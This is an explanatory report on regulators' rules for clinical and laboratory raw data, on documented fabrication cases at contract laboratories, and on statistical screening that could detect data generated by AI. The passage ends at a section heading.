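# How drug and device regulators could require proof of where raw data came from

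## What counts as raw data, and what would prove its origin?

Before a company may sell a new medicine, or many kinds of medical device, an outside organization has to judge whether the product works and is safe enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines, and private certification firms called notified bodies review most of the riskier devices.

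Neither agency runs the studies it relies on. The company or institution responsible for a study, called its sponsor, pays for the work and submits the results. Clinics and hospitals, called sites, enrol and treat the participants in a clinical trial, and outside firms called contract laboratories run many of the other tests. The regulator's staff become involved at the end and cannot watch a nurse take a reading, so they rely on the records that people and machines made at the time, which they can send inspectors to examine. Forging a large and convincing set of these records used to take a lot of work. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images or numbers resembling the examples it learned from, has made it much easier, so regulators now have more reason to ask what a record proves.

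The terms raw data, source data and patient-level data are easily confused. Raw data, in the plain sense, are the first permanent record of a measurement or observation, such as an instrument's output file. Source data are the original record of an observation in a clinical trial, such as a hospital note, scan or laboratory result. Patient-level data are tables that the sponsor prepares from source data for analysis, with one or more rows for each participant.

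### From the arm to the approval file

Most automatic blood-pressure monitors sense small pulses of pressure in the cuff and compute the reading from them. If a monitor reads 142 over 88 on a participant in a trial of a blood-pressure drug, the pulses are usually lost and only those two figures remain. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) allows this. If the processing is an integral part of the device and can be validated, nobody has to extract and keep the unprocessed signal. EMA treats the first permanent data that anyone can obtain as the source.

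Where the reading goes next depends on the clinic. Sites report each participant's data to the sponsor on an electronic form in an electronic data capture (EDC) system. In FDA's *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations* (2013), which uses a blood-pressure monitor as one of its examples, the record that counts as the source depends on the route the reading takes. If the nurse types the reading straight into the form, or the monitor transmits it there, the form is the source. If the monitor sends it to the hospital's electronic health record, the health record is the source. If the nurse writes it on a paper chart and a colleague later copies it into the form, the chart is the source, and the site has to keep it for FDA's inspectors.

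The form should store, with each value, who or what entered it, when, and for which participant. It should also keep an audit trail, a log of later changes. FDA starts that trail when the data reach the form. If the nurse wrote 142 on the chart at nine and the colleague typed it in at four, the trail starts at four and holds no evidence of what happened at nine or of whether anyone's blood pressure was measured.

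If a participant instead wears a monitor at home, FDA asks sponsors to record the device as the originator of the reading, according to its October 2024 guidance on electronic systems in clinical investigations. For inspections, FDA treats the first durable database to which the device transmits as the location of the source data, and it does not intend to inspect individual devices. It acknowledges that access controls are hard to build into a wearable sensor, and recommends that sites tell participants that nobody else should wear it. If the reading reaches the trial through the patient's health record, naming the record as the originator is enough, because FDA does not expect sponsors to find out which users and devices contributed to the record.

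The reading moves from the EDC system into the sponsor's database, where data managers query odd values and settle units and codes. Programmers then build two sets of standard tables. In the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), the reading is one row with the participant's number, the type of measurement, the value, the unit and the date. In the Analysis Data Model (ADaM), it is used to calculate a derived figure, such as the change in pressure since the start of the trial. Data from ordinary care go through more steps. In July 2024 guidance on studies that use health records and insurance claims, FDA describes how these data move from the original record through a clinical repository and a data warehouse, often with names removed, to a table for the study. Sponsors should check such data against the original source, such as a discharge note. Under FDA's *Data Standards for Drug and Biological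 Product Submissions Containing Real-World Data* (2023), they should also have processes that document additions, deletions and alterations from the source system to the final table.

FDA reviewers receive the tables, since most drug applications must include study data in standard electronic form. EMA reviewers usually receive only clinical summaries and study reports, where the 142 has been averaged with other values, and some individual data as PDF listings.

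An inspector can check the row in the submission against the form, and the form against the chart. The inspector cannot check the chart against anything earlier, because nobody can go back and measure the participant's blood pressure that morning.

### A device test at a contract laboratory

Data from a laboratory test of a device takes a shorter path to the regulator. In a common safety test for a new catheter, a contract laboratory soaks the material in fluid, puts the fluid on cultured cells and measures how many survive. An instrument writes a file, a technician fills in a worksheet, the laboratory writes a report, and the sponsor puts the report in its application.

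The US rules for this work are FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023), part 58 of title 21 of the federal regulations. They apply to drug and device safety experiments on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them. They do not apply to studies in people or to work that only establishes physical or chemical characteristics, such as the force at which the same catheter snaps. A sponsor that hires a contract laboratory must tell it that the study comes under the rules. The laboratory must let FDA inspect its facility and copy its records. If it refuses, FDA will not consider the study, though the sponsor may still have to submit the results.

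Fewer independent parties are involved here than in the blood-pressure reading. One firm makes the measurement, holds the records and writes the report, and the sponsor pays that firm.

### Two official meanings of "raw data"

In part 58, raw data are worksheets, records, memoranda and notes that result from original observations and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study report. They can include photographs and data recorded by automated instruments. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of the term, except that FDA also accepts exact copies of the original records, and a dated, signed transcript in place of a tape.

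EMA has used "raw data" to mean something else. *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022) defines raw data as "individual patient data from clinical studies" in a structured format from which statisticians derive their analyses, and explicitly includes SDTM and ADaM datasets. These datasets are patient-level, but they are the sponsor's own finished tables, several transformations away from the original measurements. EMA has since dropped the phrase. Its web page *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* describes the project, which EMA has extended until further notice, as a pilot on "clinical study data". The old wording remains in the pilot's email address and, in quotation marks, in EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*.

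A demand that regulators "see the raw data" can therefore mean two very different things. A sponsor could meet it in EMA's 2022 sense without letting anyone look at a chart or instrument file. The international standard for clinical trials, E6(R3), avoids the phrase "raw data". It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. E6(R3) replaced the previous version's "source documents and data" with "source records", according to *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP). The glossary in EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) defines source records as original documents or data, with their relevant metadata, or certified copies, and includes data from wearables and sensors.

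### What ALCOA++ asks of a record

Metadata describe a record, including its time, user, device and units. EMA regards them as part of the original record and warns that losing them may make the data unusable. For example, a value of 142 can't be interpreted without knowing whose it is, its unit and when it was measured.

Regulators judge records and their metadata against lists of qualities. FDA's 2013 guidance has five, called ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. EMA's 2023 guideline has ten, called ALCOA++.

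| Principle | What EMA asks | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Metadata identify the person or system behind the data and, where the data are critical enough, the device | Form: a valid login can satisfy it |
| Legible | People can read the data in context; any compression or coding is reversible | Form |
| Contemporaneous | Capture happens at the time of the observation, with a clock tied to an external standard | Form, on the assumption that there was an observation |
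| Original | The record is the first capture, or a certified copy | Form, on the same assumption |
| Accurate | The data are "an accurate representation of the observations made" | Truth |
| Complete | The record, with metadata and audit trail, allows a reader to reconstruct the event | Form, on the assumption that there was an event |
| Consistent | Definitions and processes stay the same; checks catch or prevent contradictions | Form |
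| Enduring | The data stay intact for as long as the rules require | Form |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can get at the data throughout their life | Form |
| Traceable | Changes leave the original visible and come with an explanation where necessary | Form |

"Accurate" is the only principle in the table that directly concerns whether data are true, and EMA's measures for it, such as controlled coding and validated transfers between systems, mostly guard against handling mistakes. EMA adds that metadata could, "where appropriate", contain information that confirms accuracy, but it does not describe that information. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 142 over 88 during the scheduled visit, under the right login, without taking the reading, the entry meets every principle except accuracy, and nothing in the record shows that the reading was never taken.

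ALCOA++ still protects well against loss, mix-ups and unrecorded changes, which probably spoil far more data than fabrication does. It also makes fabrication harder, because a forger has to be logged in at the right time or tamper with the clock. But it assumes that an observation took place. ICH's definition of data integrity, which replaces some of EMA's qualities with "secure" and "reliable", has no separate test for whether one did either.

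Provenance would close the gap. It is evidence of where, when, by whom and with what device a record was made, and of every change since. FDA's 2024 guidance on health records includes a similar idea, "data traceability", which a law firm's summary on JD Supra describes as the method, such as an audit trail, that lets a reader understand where data came from and how they entered the health record. Provenance differs from metadata in how much weight it carries as evidence. The entry "Monitor no. 7, 09:02" is metadata whether the monitor wrote it or a person typed it. It becomes evidence to the extent that nobody who stood to gain from a false reading could have written it.

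For the blood-pressure reading, good proof of origin would be a record that the monitor itself made at the time, linked to the participant, with a copy stored where neither the site nor the sponsor could change it. Even then, the monitor might have measured someone other than the participant. Proof of origin also wouldn't show that the reading was accurate, because the monitor could have been badly calibrated.

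### Fabrication, falsification and synthetic data

Fabrication means making up data or results and recording them as real. Falsification means changing, omitting or manipulating real data or results so that the record no longer matches what happened. These are the usual meanings in research misconduct policies; the ICH glossary has no entry for either word. Generative fabrication means using generative AI to produce records of measurements, patients or tests that never existed, and presenting those records as real.

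Synthetic data are artificial data that their makers openly describe as such. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, by Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie (2025), lists several respectable uses, including sharing data without exposing patients and strengthening the signal from groups that a dataset underrepresents. They quote FDA's own glossary, which defines synthetic data as artificial data "intended to mimic the properties and relationships seen in real patient data". A skilled forger's dataset would also fit that definition, so the difference is that synthetic data are labelled as artificial. That label can be lost, and they warn that researchers may struggle to tell synthetic data from real data once people mix the two. They recommend tagging the synthetic values inside the dataset and attaching a "data card", a short structured summary of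 provenance, composition and intended use.

### Four ways a false value gets in

A clinic can invent patients, complete with histories, consent forms and blood pressures. Because the false record enters at the very beginning, the chart, the case report form and the sponsor's tables all agree. Any evidence that contradicts them would be outside the trial's files, such as an appointment book that lists no visit or the records of a pharmacy that dispensed nothing.

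A contract laboratory can invent a test in much the same way, by copying or generating an instrument file and a worksheet for an experiment it never ran. Here the firm controls every record on the path, but physical evidence might still reveal the fabrication, such as an unopened sample or an instrument that was idle when the test was supposedly run.

Falsification, in which a sponsor alters real records, is easier to detect, at least in principle, because a true original exists somewhere else. FDA recommends that the clinical investigator, the doctor in charge at the site, keep control of the completed forms and give inspectors access to the source data. Anyone who compares the sponsor's table with the site's copy will find the change. This protection is weaker when the only source is a database that a contractor runs for the sponsor, as may be the case for readings from home monitors.

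In the last case, a false value enters a trial without anyone being dishonest. A clinic uses AI software to draft visit notes from a recorded conversation, the software fills in a plausible blood pressure that nobody took, and a busy doctor signs the note. An EMA rule would prevent this inside the trial's own data-collection tools, where it bans prefilled or automatically filled fields unless staff cannot edit them and the values derive from data already entered, as body surface area does. But the note-writing software works in the hospital's health record, before the data reaches those tools. If the trial draws on that record, the invented value arrives with the health record as its originator, which is all the identification FDA asks for. The value isn't labeled synthetic because nobody knew it was. Searching for a motive wouldn't find it either, because the doctor, the site and the sponsor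 all believe the number. Only a mark made when the value was written, showing whether it came from a monitor or from software, would reveal the error.

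## How has fabricated data reached regulators, and what exposed it?

On 20 February 2024, FDA warned makers of medical devices that a growing number of contract laboratories were selling them unreliable test results. Some laboratories had invented the data, and others had copied them from another company's submission. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), FDA called the trend alarming and said that numerous laboratories in China and India were involved, but it did not say how many laboratories or products were affected. Many devices reach the US market when their maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and FDA said it could not find a device equivalent when its submission contained such data.

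FDA has since published what it found at several of these laboratories, and its letters are unusually detailed about how it caught them.

### Animals that grew too much alike

Six days after the warning, FDA investigators arrived at Mid-Link, a contract laboratory in Tianjin, China. Much of its work was biocompatibility testing, which checks whether a device's materials harm living tissue. Technicians weigh the animals in these tests because a poisoned animal tends to lose weight. At Mid-Link, many animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between one weighing and the next.

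The investigators asked the firm's president and a study director whether that was possible, and both said it was not. The study director explained that when technicians could not get a stable reading, they added something to the previous day's weight. FDA called these data fabricated in the warning letter that followed in September, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024). The technicians had made the numbers up rather than copied them, and FDA noticed because they had done it carelessly.

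FDA also had evidence in its own files, which include reports that the same laboratory wrote for different device companies. Its analysts found that Mid-Link had reported identical or nearly identical cell-toxicity results from different dates, and identical sets of starting weights for groups of guinea pigs weighed on different dates. They also considered the bleeding scores and weight gains implausible in a pig study of a product that reinforces surgical staples. On 26 February 2025, FDA told Mid-Link that it had "no reason to believe that any data that you have produced are reliable" and that it would reject all the firm's studies until the firm had dealt with the problem. Mid-Link had promised an investigation and asked for a meeting, but FDA refused to meet because the firm had not yet given a substantive answer.

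In May 2025 FDA did the same to SDWH, the trading name of a testing institute at Soochow University in Suzhou. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the evidence again included guinea pig weight gains that FDA found implausible. FDA had also inspected this laboratory in early 2024, but it said it found the copied or falsified results through "data analysis".

FDA currently lists such cases in its *Notifications on Data Integrity*, a notice that Lachman Consultants, a regulatory consultancy, dates to 25 June 2026. It links to the letters to Mid-Link and SDWH and to a third letter, to CCIC Huatongwei, another laboratory in Suzhou.

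FDA inspectors visited the laboratory CCIC in January 2025. FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) reports that the files of nine guinea pig studies, run by four study directors, contained six pages of source data that staff had photocopied from one study to another, signatures included. In seven implant studies, staff appeared to have photocopied the observation sheets and changed only the week number and date. Templates for final reports already contained results and conclusions, and the archive held no tissue blocks for any study. For a test that checks rabbits for fever, the laboratory had kept only a handwritten transcript of the machine readings, so the raw data no longer existed.

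In June 2026, the FDA sent CCIC a letter about reports the agency had received (FDA, 2026). Rabbits implanted with different device components in their muscles had identical tissue scores. Guinea pigs in different studies had the same starting and final weights as each other, and sometimes the same identification number. In seven studies, staff recorded no bleeding, pus or other abnormality in any of 84 rabbits with a total of 560 implant sites, although every rabbit had undergone surgery.

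Some of the other oddities did not involve copying. Guinea pigs gained weight at an almost constant rate, and every mouse in the toxicity tests was heavier at each weighing than at the one before, whereas real animals' weights fluctuate.

CCIC replied that its guinea pigs came from one supplier at similar weights and grew up in the same conditions, and that poor animal welfare might also explain the similarity. FDA answered that controlled conditions do not remove biological variation and that poor care would probably increase it. The firm admitted that staff had photocopied blank forms that were already signed and dated, "to improve operational efficiency", but said technicians then filled in the observations on the spot. FDA did not accept this, because the handwritten slashes in the column for abnormal symptoms were also identical. When the firm sent new data for one mouse study, those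 weights also rose in a nearly straight line.

A single pair of animals with matching weights would have proved very little. CCIC gave the starting weights of its guinea pigs as 300.0 to 330.0 grams, which allows 301 values at a tenth of a gram. If the gains spread over another 101 values and every combination is equally likely, two animals match on both weights about once in 30,000 comparisons. FDA had received more than 100 of CCIC's reports on this test, covering more than 1,000 animals. Since 1,000 animals make about 500,000 pairs, about 16 matches should occur by chance.

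If two reports cover 30 animals each and each animal is compared with the one that has the same number in the other report, the chance of at least one match is about one in a thousand, and the chance of two is about one in two million. Real weights bunch around an average, so matches are more likely than this. FDA therefore based its argument on frequency, because individual reports contained an improbably high number of matches, some of them with the same animal number.

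None of these letters includes the number of devices affected. The nearest figure is 100-odd guinea pig reports from CCIC, which cover one type of test at one laboratory.

It was hard for the device companies to catch any of this. FDA expects them to verify all outside results and notice any that are plainly impossible, and it does not accept a laboratory's accreditation as a substitute. Yet in the 2024 warning it conceded that a company may find it difficult to know whether its data came from someone else's submission. Lenz (2025) calls it impossible in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, a post on a blog about FDA law. That seems right for copied data, because a company sees only its own report and the copying shows only when someone compares two companies' reports.

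FDA caught another Chinese laboratory, Jiangsu Kerbio, mostly through an on-site inspection. On 21 January 2025, an investigator saw an employee filling in old records, covering days 1 to 26, for a study that was still running. Other records showed one person shaving three rabbits for one study and weighing three for another, both at exactly 17:19. The laboratory's quality unit had signed statements that it audited the raw data in 63 studies, but it had audit records for only three. FDA described these findings in a warning letter, *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025). Kerbio is not among the three firms from which the agency has said it will reject all data.

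### Blood samples from the wrong volunteer

Generic drugs have had the same problem for longer. A company that wants to sell a generic usually runs a bioequivalence study to show that the generic reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take each drug on a separate occasion. Staff draw blood at set times, and a laboratory measures the drug's concentration in each sample. The measurements form a curve that rises and falls over time. Statisticians compare the curves' peaks and the areas under them, and regulators normally want the 90% confidence interval for each ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125%.

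If a generic looks likely to fail its comparison with the original drug, a dishonest contractor can put one volunteer's blood into tubes labelled for another, or test the same blood as both the original and the generic, so that the two agree. The instrument's output file is then a genuine measurement of the drug in real blood, but the sample's label is false.

Reviewers can still detect the swap from the curves. How quickly a drug enters and leaves the blood depends on a person's stomach, liver, kidneys and size, and it varies from week to week in the same person. Two volunteers' curves should therefore differ at most time points. If they differ only by the few percent of random error in each measurement, all the blood most likely came from one person. A computer check for exact duplicates would miss this because two measurements of the same blood rarely agree to the last digit, so reviewers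 have to look for curves that are too similar.

Two early cases involved the contractors Cetero Research in Houston and Semler Research Center in Bangalore. *‘Be Honest’*, an article from the trade publisher Citeline, lists both among the contractors where data integrity problems, including clinical trial fraud, came to light. In 2011, FDA found that Cetero staff had falsified documents and manipulated samples. In 2016, its inspectors found that Semler staff had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples, and FDA told drug companies to repeat their Semler studies elsewhere.

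Austrian and German inspectors found exceptionally similar samples from different patients at Panexcell, a contractor in India, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. They also found that staff had recorded the wrong temperature for a room where they processed samples. EMA's committee for human medicines, the CHMP, looked for adequate evidence from other sources on the medicines that Panexcell had tested for EU companies, found none, and recommended suspending them.

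FDA inspected two Indian contractors, Panexcell and Synchron, in 2019. It also analyzed data the firms had produced for several drug applications, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. In 2021 FDA declared the data from both firms unacceptable. The decision affected more than 100 generic drug applications, possibly as many as 200, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating*. FDA gave the applicants 30 days to say whether they would repeat their studies elsewhere or withdraw their products.

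Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, was a bigger case in Europe than in the United States. An inspection found irregularities in its study data and weaknesses in the computer systems that managed the data. In December 2023 EMA finished reviewing over 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for EU companies and recommended suspending many of them. Some companies asked for a re-examination, and an EMA committee confirmed the recommendation on 21 March 2024 (EMA, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2024).

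In the United States, FDA told Synapse that it had evidence of falsification and that the firm had offered no "legitimate, scientifically valid reason" to trust its other data. At the time, the agency knew of 39 affected applications, 35 for generics and four for new drugs, according to an FDA official's email in *Hundreds Of Drugs Remain On The Market After Fraudulent Trials*, an article on the patient-safety site MedShadow. EMA's figure of 400 and FDA's 39 differ partly because EMA counted medicines and FDA counted applications, some of them still pending.

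In 2025 FDA acted against Raptim Research, another Indian contractor, over tests that measure how much of a drug passes through donated human skin. FDA reviewers found nearly identical results from skin donors in different studies, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

EMA recommends suspending affected medicines unless there is adequate evidence from another source. FDA instead changes the product's rating to "BX", meaning the data are insufficient to show that it can replace the original. A BX drug remains approved and doctors can still prescribe it, but FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically. After the Synapse case, MedShadow founder Suzanne Robotti, who has sat on an FDA advisory committee, argued that the agency should require companies to withdraw such drugs until they have confirmed safety and efficacy. FDA would not disclose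 which Synapse applications were affected.

In the Raptim case, FDA said it had found no information that the drugs were unsafe or ineffective. This is fairly weak reassurance, because if a generic delivered too little of its drug, some patients would do a bit worse and few doctors would report that as a fault in the tablet. But a fake study does not show that the tablet is bad, and patients can be harmed if they stop a medicine suddenly.

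### What a forger with a generator could avoid

Most of these forgers could either copy real data or invent numbers by hand. Copied data had the irregularities of real animals and people, but a match existed somewhere in the regulator's files. Numbers invented by hand avoided that problem but tended to be too neat, like Mid-Link's half-grams. Generative AI removes much of this difficulty. A forger could use it to produce new weights for 30 guinea pigs, with ordinary scatter, a few bad days and one infected wound, without taking any values from another report.

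| Clue | Where it turned up | Would generated records have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same numbers in different reports | Mid-Link, CCIC | No, unless the software reproduces its examples |
| Near-identical results from different people | Panexcell, Raptim | No, unless the forger asks for them |
| The same handwriting on different pages | CCIC | No, if the software draws each page afresh |
| Fixed increments or straight-line growth | Mid-Link, CCIC | Only if the forger is careless |
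| One person doing two jobs at once | Kerbio | Possibly; the forger has to keep staff and equipment consistent across every study |
| Missing tissue | CCIC | Yes; software cannot make tissue |
| Staff filling in old records | Kerbio | Perhaps, if an inspector is in the room |

If laboratories fabricated data with a generator, clues in the building, such as missing tissue or an impossible staff timetable, would remain more useful than clues in the numbers. They are also the most expensive to collect, because someone has to travel to the laboratory. Laboratories often know that inspectors are coming. FDA announced its visit to CCIC on 27 December 2024 and arrived on 6 January. Someone had modified every study folder on the archivist's portable drive on or about 5 January. Staff said they had been adding protocols and sample forms that they should have archived earlier. With a generator, ten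 days' notice would be enough to add far more material.

In October 2024, Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told generic drug makers that the agency would use AI on applications it already held and that cheating would be easy to find, Citeline reported. He is probably right about old cases. Software can search thousands of past reports for suspicious similarities much faster than people can, and it may well find more cases like Panexcell. Such searches help much less with fabricated data that don't resemble anything else in the files.

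In the cases described here, FDA and EMA found copied results, photocopied forms, made-up weights and swapped samples, and neither agency attributed any of the data to generative AI. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to fabricate data this way.

One reason is the wording of FDA's standard conclusion, that a laboratory "copied the results of another study or created falsified or otherwise invalid data". The second half would cover data generated by software as well as data made up by hand, and FDA can reject the data without establishing which method the laboratory used.

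Cases also take a long time to become public. CCIC was inspected in January 2025, FDA's decision came in June 2026, and the studies were older. FDA spent two years on Panexcell and Synchron before announcing anything. Software that can produce a convincing study file is recent, so a laboratory that began using it in 2025 might not appear in a public letter until 2027 or later.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no laboratory has submitted generated data to FDA, mainly because nobody knows what share of such data FDA would catch. Suppose that ten laboratories had submitted some. If FDA catches half of such laboratories, the chance that it would have caught none of the ten is about one in a thousand. If it catches one in twenty, the chance is about 60%, so FDA would probably have no cases on record whether or not the ten had submitted generated data.

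Forgers may not have needed AI because photocopying worked. FDA found that CCIC's photocopying continued for several years, across different types of study and different staff, and that the resulting reports went into companies' submissions. A laboratory in that position had little reason to learn a new method, but it has more reason now because FDA's letters describe in detail the signs its analysts looked for.

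## Can statistical screening tell generated data from real data?

Suspicious numbers, such as weights that matched across reports or gains of exactly half a gram, exposed most of the forgers in FDA's letters. Statisticians have many tests for signs like these. Academics and journals use them on published trials, and drug companies use them during a trial to decide which clinics to look at more closely.

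Statistical screening tests can catch fabricated data because people are bad at inventing measurements. Software makes different mistakes, and it makes fewer when someone corrects it. A test that catches human forgers may therefore miss generated data, and the only way to find out is to try the test on generated files.

### Digits, dates and spread

An automatic blood-pressure monitor should produce every final digit about equally often, so in 200 readings each digit should come last about 20 times. Suppose one site's 200 readings end in 0 only eight times and in 7 thirty-two times, with the other digits each appearing between 10 and 26 times. Chance alone would make the digits this uneven about three times in a thousand. People who invent numbers often produce a pattern like this because they avoid round figures and favour certain digits.

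An honest site can fail the same test. A nurse who reads blood pressure off a dial tends to round to the nearest ten, so many of the site's readings will end in zero. It is safer to compare a site's final digits with those from other sites that use the same equipment than with a perfectly even spread.

A related check uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many large collections of numbers, with 1 first about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. A departure from this pattern is not a reliable sign of fraud in most clinical data, although a review by Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, treats it as one. For example, nearly all genuine systolic blood pressures begin with 1. Bradshaw and Payne (2021) point out in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* that the pattern may not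 form when the values have tight upper and lower limits.

Visit dates are simpler to check. Many clinics see trial participants only on weekdays, but if a forger picks 12 visit dates at random, the chance that none falls on a weekend is (5/7)^12, or about 2%. One Sunday visit at such a clinic is reason to ask about it, and ten are hard to explain.

People also underestimate how much real measurements vary. Suppose systolic pressure has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 18 across the patients in a trial, and one site with 30 patients reports a standard deviation of 9. If that site's patients are like the others, a spread that narrow would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Analysts run the same check on repeated readings from one person, because a real patient's pressure varies from visit to visit.

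Comparing treatment groups can also reveal invented data. Random allocation makes the groups similar at the start of a trial but not identical, and forgers often make them too similar, or occasionally too different, according to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*. An unusual spread in the results can be a warning sign too. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026) note in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* that such spreads helped uncover misconduct cases that led to more than 200 retractions.

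A forger with software can pass all of these checks fairly easily. A random-number generator produces evenly distributed digits, one line of code removes weekend dates, and anyone who knows the right standard deviation can specify it.

### Measurements that belong together

Correlation is harder to fake. It measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. In real people, height correlates with weight and kidney function with age. Someone who makes up a table one column at a time will lose these links even if each column looks realistic on its own.

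In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a table of 6,166 surgical patients and compared it with data from real patients at a hospital in Seoul. When they only described the columns, the generated data matched poorly. The average patient weighed 97 kilograms instead of 62, and half had diabetes instead of a tenth. When they supplied the real averages, spreads and percentages, 12 of the 13 columns showed no significant difference from the real data, though one of the 12 was only the case number.

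The column that failed was body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. GPT-4o had calculated it correctly for each patient, but the average was 23.60 in the generated table and 23.32 in the real one.

Barr and colleagues did not test correlations, but their figures allow a rough check. Taller people tend to be heavier, which keeps BMI within a fairly narrow range. If height and weight are unrelated, a table contains too many tall, light patients and short, heavy ones, and BMI varies more. The published confidence intervals imply a BMI standard deviation of about 3.6 for the real patients and 5.2 for the generated ones. Unrelated heights and weights with the same averages and spreads would give a standard deviation of about 5 and an average BMI of about 23.6. So GPT-4o very probably generated each patient's height and weight independently.

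The check requires the analyst to know what the correlation should be. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* (Proschan and Shaw, 2020) shows that it is extremely difficult to prove that a trial's baseline data are inconsistent with chance when nothing is known about the correlations between the variables. If one group happens to be heavier, it will probably also have higher blood pressure and blood sugar, so all three differences may have come from a single chance difference in weight.

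### One score for each site

Dozens of sites in a large trial follow the same protocol, so the other sites can serve as a reference for each one. Central statistical monitoring makes this comparison to find sites whose data look unusual. Sites are expected to differ somewhat, since patients in Lisbon are not the same as patients in Helsinki, so the better methods flag only differences larger than ordinary variation between sites.

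With hundreds of tests per site, nobody can read the results one by one. Software therefore combines them. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site is like the rest. The software averages the p-values on a logarithmic scale:

combined value = exp( Σ wⱼ ln pⱼ / Σ wⱼ )

Here pⱼ is the result of test j and wⱼ is its weight, which is lower for tests that largely repeat one another. The software then calculates the probability that an ordinary site would get a combined value that low. The score is the negative base-10 logarithm of this probability, so a score of 1.3 means a probability of 5%, a score of 2 means 1%, and a score of 4 means one in 10,000.

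Suppose a site has results of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 on four unrelated tests, none of which reaches the usual 5% threshold. The combined value is about 0.087. An ordinary site would get a value that low only about 1.2% of the time, so the score is 1.9 and the software flags the site. Many small oddities can add up to a strong signal, even if a monitor would dismiss each one individually.

*A computationally simple central monitoring procedure* (van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler approach, which runs seven checks on the data that sites collect when patients join a trial. Each check flags roughly the most unusual 10% of sites, and a site with three or more flags needs investigation. If the checks were independent, an honest site would get three or more flags about 2.6% of the time, so a trial with 60 honest sites would produce one or two false alarms on average.

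False alarms matter because fraud is probably rare. Suppose that ten sites in a thousand invent data, and that a screen catches nine of them while flagging 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 sites, about 50 of them honest. Such a screen is useful for choosing which sites to inspect, but a flag alone is far too weak to establish that a site invented data.

### The stroke trial

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) is one of the few trials in which researchers could try these methods on a court-confirmed fraud. Between 1989 and 1995, it enrolled 7,040 people who had recently had a stroke or mini-stroke, at 60 centres in 13 countries. They received aspirin, dipyridamole (another drug that helps prevent clots), both drugs, or a placebo. One neurologist in the Dutch town of Almelo reported 438 of the participants.

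The trial's leaders became suspicious partly because one neurologist was recruiting patients so quickly. Some visits had taken place on weekends, and some while the neurologist was on holiday. In June 1992 statisticians examined the centre's data in detail and found that blood pressures varied far too little, as did the number of leftover capsules that patients supposedly returned. An audit followed in January 1993.

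Tests on the blood samples settled the matter that June. Every sample contained both aspirin and dipyridamole, although only a quarter of the participants should have been taking both, and some concentrations were far higher than the prescribed doses could produce. Plasma proteins then showed that the samples were mixtures of blood from a few people.

The participants' names mostly belonged to real stroke patients from the neurologist's clinic, who had never received the trial drugs. Igiogbe (2026) reports in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, an article in *Felix*, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, that nearly all of those whom investigators interviewed said they had never enrolled, and that a court confirmed at least 349 had taken no part. The court convicted the neurologist. The trial's leaders excluded all the centre's data, which did not materially change the results.

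Almost three decades later, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) used the trial's database to test whether software would have found the centre. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, they ran 838 tests on each of the 60 centres. The analysts knew that the trial contained a fraud but not where it was or what form it took.

Five centres scored above 1.3. If all 60 had been honest, about three would have scored that high by chance. Almelo had the second-highest score, 4.14, which an ordinary centre would reach about once in 14,000 times. It had reported only serious side effects, and its laboratory results and vital signs varied too little between patients and within the same patient.

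The top-ranked centre, with a score of 5.0, was honest. The software had correctly identified it as the most unusual centre in the trial, because its 113 patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere, with more severe bleeding and more abnormal test results.

De Viron and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the data available at earlier dates. Almelo didn't stand out when a fifth of its data had come in. It first crossed the threshold in May 1991, with a quarter of its data in, about a year before the trial's own statisticians began their assessment. It ranked only fourth then, with a score of 1.73, and had already enrolled 205 supposed patients.

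The result is impressive, but it comes from only one case. Most of the researchers work for CluePoints, which sells the software, and they concede that they used clean data, whereas a trial in progress has many gaps and typing errors that could hide fraud. Van den Bor's seven checks also found the false centre, and de Viron and colleagues identify the data as coming from ESPS2, so both methods detected the same clumsy forgery. Van den Bor and colleagues asked for tests on other trials with known fabrication, but such trials are hard to find because sponsors rarely publish confirmed cases.

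With today's software, the neurologist could have corrected almost everything behind that score of 4.14 by generating data with ordinary scatter, missed doses and a believable number of headaches. But the blood in the tubes would have been the same, and patients would still have told interviewers that they had never joined the study.

### Data made to pass

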